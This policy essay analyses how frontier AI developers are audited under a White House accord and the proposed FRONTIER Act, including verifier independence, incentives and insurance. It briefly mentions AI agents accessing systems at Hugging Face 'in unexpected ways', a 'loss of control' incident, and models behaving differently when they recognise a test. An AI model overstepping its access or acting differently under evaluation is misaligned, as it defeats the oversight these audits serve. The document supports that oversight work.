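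New reactor companies may not feel that they share a risk with the rest of the industry. Of the nine companies in a federal programme to start up advanced reactors quickly, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Others said they might join later, and some had not yet built anything to inspect. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits for reliability. Established operators cannot make the newcomers join, but they would probably be harmed too if a new reactor had an accident.

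## Outside auditors under the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

INPO inspects plants that a regulator can shut down. Six American AI companies have also agreed to let outsiders check their safety controls, but no regulator enforces their agreement. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and settled its first deadlines on 3 December. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general; see Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*.) The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make outside checks compulsory for large developers and have the government license some of the people who do them. As written, neither the accord nor the bill would stop a developer from choosing who examines it.

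### What the six companies agreed to do

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The accord gave no dates for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies have since agreed with the administration's AI task force.

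| What each company has agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

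Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to apply, which is an odd sequence. An auditor could spend January pointing out gaps in the draft standards, but would then be judging controls it had helped to design. The standards are "internal", so each company will presumably write its own. They should at least cover the right subject. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as wanting controls that stop models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

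The accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and no company has to publish them. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it.

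A company whose risk management is cosmetic could therefore keep every promise by hiring a friendly firm, limiting the work to controls it knows are sound, showing the report to its board and telling customers that it has an independent auditor. By January all six companies will probably be able to say they have one, so the statement will not help outsiders tell them apart. Outsiders could learn more if companies also disclosed the auditor's name, the questions it was asked and the systems it could access.

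A company that commissions a thorough audit takes a legal risk. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and plaintiffs' lawyers in such a case can ask for internal reports. A written finding that the company's controls don't work would be very useful to them. For this reason, INPO's members agreed to keep its reports out of lawsuits. The accord's signatories have no such protection, so they may prefer to ask their auditors narrow questions.

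### The case for voluntary terms

President Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing" among AI companies and that outsiders would find it hard to get inside such complex models. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse the models. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that technical progress had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

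Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies agreed on dates nine weeks after signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Legislators could also learn from a voluntary trial what works before they make it compulsory.

The argument from complexity is weaker. Complexity is a reason to employ people who understand the models, but not to leave open who those people are. Johnson's point about obsolescence applies to rules about how to test a model, which might be out of date within a year. But a rule that an auditor must not own shares in the company or help to design what it audits would need few changes however fast the models improved.

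Whether companies will be frank with the government also depends on how officials use what they learn. The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting that designation in court, so it has reason to be careful about which problems it volunteers to the task force.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

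Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before starting, use defined criteria, state what they left out, and have someone independent review the quality of their work.

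Desai has an obvious interest in accreditation rules, which would favour firms that are already accredited. So does A-LIGN, another audit firm. Its commentary in Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. But their self-interest fits Akerlof's model. If developers lose nothing by hiring the cheapest auditor, a firm that does the work properly must either charge more and lose clients or do less work. Auditors in Gujarat charged plants less than proper measurements would have cost.

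The rules could still favour the wrong skills. Firms like Schellman know how to check records, controls and conflicts of interest, while organisations like METR know how a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. A licence designed around accounting practice could shut out the few people with the second kind of knowledge. Desai acknowledges that the work requires both backgrounds and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

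### A small market with close ties

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. By comparison, three researchers recently investigated the most serious known AI incident in six days on site. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

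On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners proposed standards for evaluators in a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They say that no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They also ask companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

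Large consultancies would find the condition about other business the hardest to meet. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, a damaging report on them would hurt Accenture's sales. A specialist non-profit has fewer such ties but may depend on a handful of AI companies for access, as METR does. Using several evaluators would reduce the risk that one goes easy on the company, provided the company cannot drop an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes.

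### How much an auditor has to see

"Independent audit" can mean anything from a week with a finished model to permanent access to a company's systems. In January 2026, AI auditing researchers proposed four assurance levels to distinguish these audits. The lowest is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Each higher level requires more access and relies less on what the company says.

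For the less demanding audits, auditors need to use the model, see selected test results and question staff. They can find mistakes in what they receive, but have to trust that the company has left nothing important out. To rely less on the company's word, they need original records, internal documents and interviews with people they choose themselves, so they can compare accounts. They also need to examine how the company makes decisions, because managers may ignore the results of a sound test.

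Ruling out deception takes much more. Auditors would need standing access to records of what the company trains and runs, in a form that it could not alter without their noticing. Otherwise the company could hide a dangerous model from them. But anyone able to inspect everything could also leak or steal it, and that risk would make it hard to get companies in rival countries to agree to such access.

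OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigation gave good evidence about the agents but belonged towards the lower end of such a scale. Employee-like access at Anthropic should let evaluators learn more, because they can hear about problems they did not know to ask about. The accord's auditors could end up anywhere on the scale, so a reader who sees only the word "audited" should assume the least demanding kind of audit.

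### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53. It would require a compliance auditor to report whether a company follows its own safety framework. It would also require an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate.

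| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over the past 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Frequency | Once a year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who selects the checker | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
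| Rule on pay | No payment may depend on the result | Left to regulations on conflicts of interest |
| Who sees the result | The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The government gets the report when the developer does; the public gets a summary and a redacted version within 30 days |

A company with a vague framework could easily pass a compliance audit, as SB 53 shows. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The verifier then checks whether a framework that meets the minimum is good enough for the particular company.

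The size tests leave a different gap, because the two checks apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that raised $20 billion to build superintelligence and sold nothing would need neither check. It would only have to meet the bill's basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training let smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

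Compliance auditors need relevant expertise and must have no financial interest in the developer. Unlike IVOs, they don't need a licence. To get one, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would assess even models that the company uses only internally. These internal assessments would have been relevant to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

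The bill's definition of a reportable incident would have covered that attack too, because it includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum number of injuries. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The report goes to the government in confidence, which makes disclosure less damaging to the developer.

### What counts as adequate

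A verifier would have to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. It uses the same thresholds of injury and damage for a catastrophe as SB 53.

The definition is sensible in principle, because a standard of zero risk would forbid every powerful model. But applying it requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and the catastrophe its verifiers fear would cost $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A verifier who estimates that chance at 0.5% should approve the company's safeguards, and one who estimates it at 2% should not. With so little evidence, neither could prove the other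 wrong. A developer could therefore look for an optimistic verifier, who need not be dishonest.

The same definition lets a more dangerous model pass because it is more profitable or useful, even if the people who would benefit are not those at risk. The bill requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments, and these could narrow the range of opinion.

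An IVO's work would often be closer to giving an expert opinion than to running a crash test. Crash testers can destroy a car and measure the forces on the dummy, but an IVO would have to judge a catastrophe that has not happened, along with the company's governance and monitoring. Supporters of IVOs often make the task sound more exact. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by an advocate from Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the model, describes it as a crash test of the product rather than a check on whether a company kept its word.

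### What follows an unfavourable report

An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to assess whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within a week instead of waiting for its next regular report.

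The developer could redact the public version for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security, but would have to explain the redactions. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any that seemed too broad. This is a clear improvement on an investigation in which the company has the final say over what the public learns.

Under the bill, a bad report does not automatically block a model. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development or use only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. For lesser failings, developers would mainly face publicity and pressure from officials, unless regulations required them to correct the problem. The limited consequences make the verdict less powerful, but they may also make verifiers more honest. Anthropic's staff felt great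 pressure not to find that a model had crossed a threshold when the finding would have forced a pause, and a verifier would feel similar pressure if its client's business depended on each verdict.

The ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each further day counts as a new violation. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 1.8% of revenue for a company taking in $20 billion a year. Developers could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting its findings, but not for an unfavourable assessment alone. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

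The compliance audit gives developers less reason to be candid. The bill requires them to follow their frameworks, so an auditor who reports a breach gives the attorney general evidence for a fine. Daily fines would give companies even more reason than they have under SB 53 to promise no more than the minimum.

### How a verifier would lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government about its methods, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

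This exception rightly rewards IVOs for reporting weaknesses, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later point to the one that mattered. Developers would then struggle to tell which recommendations were urgent. To qualify, an IVO must also have recommended an adequate remedy, but this limits the tactic only if the Under Secretary examines the remedies closely.

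Losing its licence is almost the only penalty an IVO would face for careless work. The bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless a claimant can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few organisations would apply for a licence. But this protection is so broad that an IVO would not be liable for a catastrophe even if it had been negligent.

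The government may also hesitate to revoke licences. If only three organisations can do the work, removing one leaves its clients without a verifier and gives the other two more power. The bill calls for a yearly report from Congress's audit office on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

### The bill's prospects and Anthropic's draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft he had written with the Democrat Lori Trahan. At the end of September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

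*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A Californian bill that would have offered developers protection from liability failed this session. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" would spare laws already in force, such as SB 53.

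Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators under the bill would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that took effect at once and lasted up to 45 days. A developer could not challenge the order in court until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds.

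Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They have a strong case on licensing, because without it the law would leave many of the same gaps as the accord. The requirement to go to court first is easier to defend. A judge ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, so the company has grounds to distrust officials who can act before a court hears the case. But a court could be too slow if the danger were real. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

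Williams and Freund suggested judging Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause by how hard it then campaigned for regulation. The draft is mixed evidence because Anthropic was asking for a law that would bind it, but a weaker one than one already before Congress.

### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

The case for private verifiers starts from the government's lack of expertise. LawAI traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies buy oversight from them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. Verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper methods and could update them faster than an agency could amend its rules.

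The essay's objection is that competition pushes verifiers to provide whatever their customers want. Developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, and a developer with a product to release wants quick approval. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this worry is justified, because a reform that included assigning auditors at random removed most false reports.

The conflict of interest is worse for AI because auditors would have few clients. A Gujarati auditor could lose one plant and still have many others. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO and there were five IVOs, each would have one client on average, and an IVO that lost its only client would have no business left. The FRONTIER Act has no rule that stops a developer from replacing its verifier after an unfavourable report or requires it to explain why. Regulations on conflicts of interest could add one. Assigning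 verifiers to developers would probably require an amendment, because the bill has each developer "retain" its own.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han warned that governments should not pay auditors only for catching violations if they cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. In an invented example, careful checking costs an auditor an extra $2 million a year, and the auditor earns $20 million for each violation it catches. With a 20% chance of catching one in a typical year, careful checking brings in $4 million on average and is worthwhile. But once developers respond by behaving better and the chance falls to 5%, it brings in only $1 million on average, and the auditor stops checking carefully.

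Under the alternative they recommend, a verifier forfeits its fee if a violation it missed is discovered. Suppose the fee is $10 million and developers with careless verifiers commit a violation in half of all years. If the government discovers a fraction d of the missed violations, a careless verifier loses an average of $5 million × d per year. Careful checking is then worth it financially if d is above 40%. This remains true after developers improve, because their improvement lasts only while the verifier stays careful.

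The FRONTIER Act's licence works in a similar way, since an IVO keeps it unless evidence emerges that the IVO missed a problem. The licence's effect therefore depends on how often such evidence emerges. If it came only from catastrophes, d would be close to zero in most years. The bill offers a better option by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A second IVO, chosen by the government, could then repeat part of the first one's work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to use this power, or a different organisation to carry out the second assessment.

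### Insurers as the auditor's client

LawAI proposes that whoever assesses a developer's risk should not work for that developer. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would have to assess the risk and would lose their own money if they were wrong. An insurer might still hire an outside auditor, but it would want an accurate one. A developer with poor safeguards would pay a higher premium or fail to get cover.

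Insurance can also correct a lack of care that is unrelated to auditors and arises because safety measures benefit people other than those who take them. In LawAI's example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while an insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims when fires do not spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers would similarly benefit if a safety method it paid for at one developer were adopted by the others.

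The proposal is hard to carry out because insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers as excluding AI from their policies instead. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to supply the missing data. The database would help insurers price frequent, moderate losses, such as break-ins by AI agents. It would help much less with a disaster that has never happened, and an insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will charge them the same.

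Even a perfectly informed insurer would care only about the losses it had to pay. In an invented example, a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, insurers can cover $10 billion of it, and the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% for a careful developer and 0.5% for a careless one.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average insured loss per year | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
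| Average total harm per year | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |

If premiums match the insured losses, care saves the developer $40 million a year, or 1% of the harm it prevents. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $100 million a year on care, even though the public would gain $4 billion. Raising the compulsory cover would strengthen the incentive, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay. The insurance also has to match what a court would make the developer pay, because an insurer has no reason to be concerned about what a developer's agents do if the law does not hold the developer liable for it.

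CSIS suggests that the government prepare to cover the largest losses, under an arrangement modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Victims would then be more likely to get compensation, but developers would have no additional reason to prevent the worst disasters unless they paid for the government's share according to their risk.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) instead describes a system of shared liability, in which each developer would bear part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. Developers might respond by forming a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done, and by monitoring one another or sharing safety methods. Because there are so few developers, each would have a large stake in the others' conduct, as nuclear operators do. They would also be better than any insurer at recognising a careless rival. However, they would have to reveal valuable secrets to one another,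 and a disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer might exhaust the others' funds too.

Insurance therefore looks most useful for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs as well, and does not treat insurance as a substitute for verification. Insurers could become good customers for IVOs because inaccurate reports could cost them money. The public has the most at stake in catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, which is a good reason for a public body to choose the verifier and pay it from a levy on developers.
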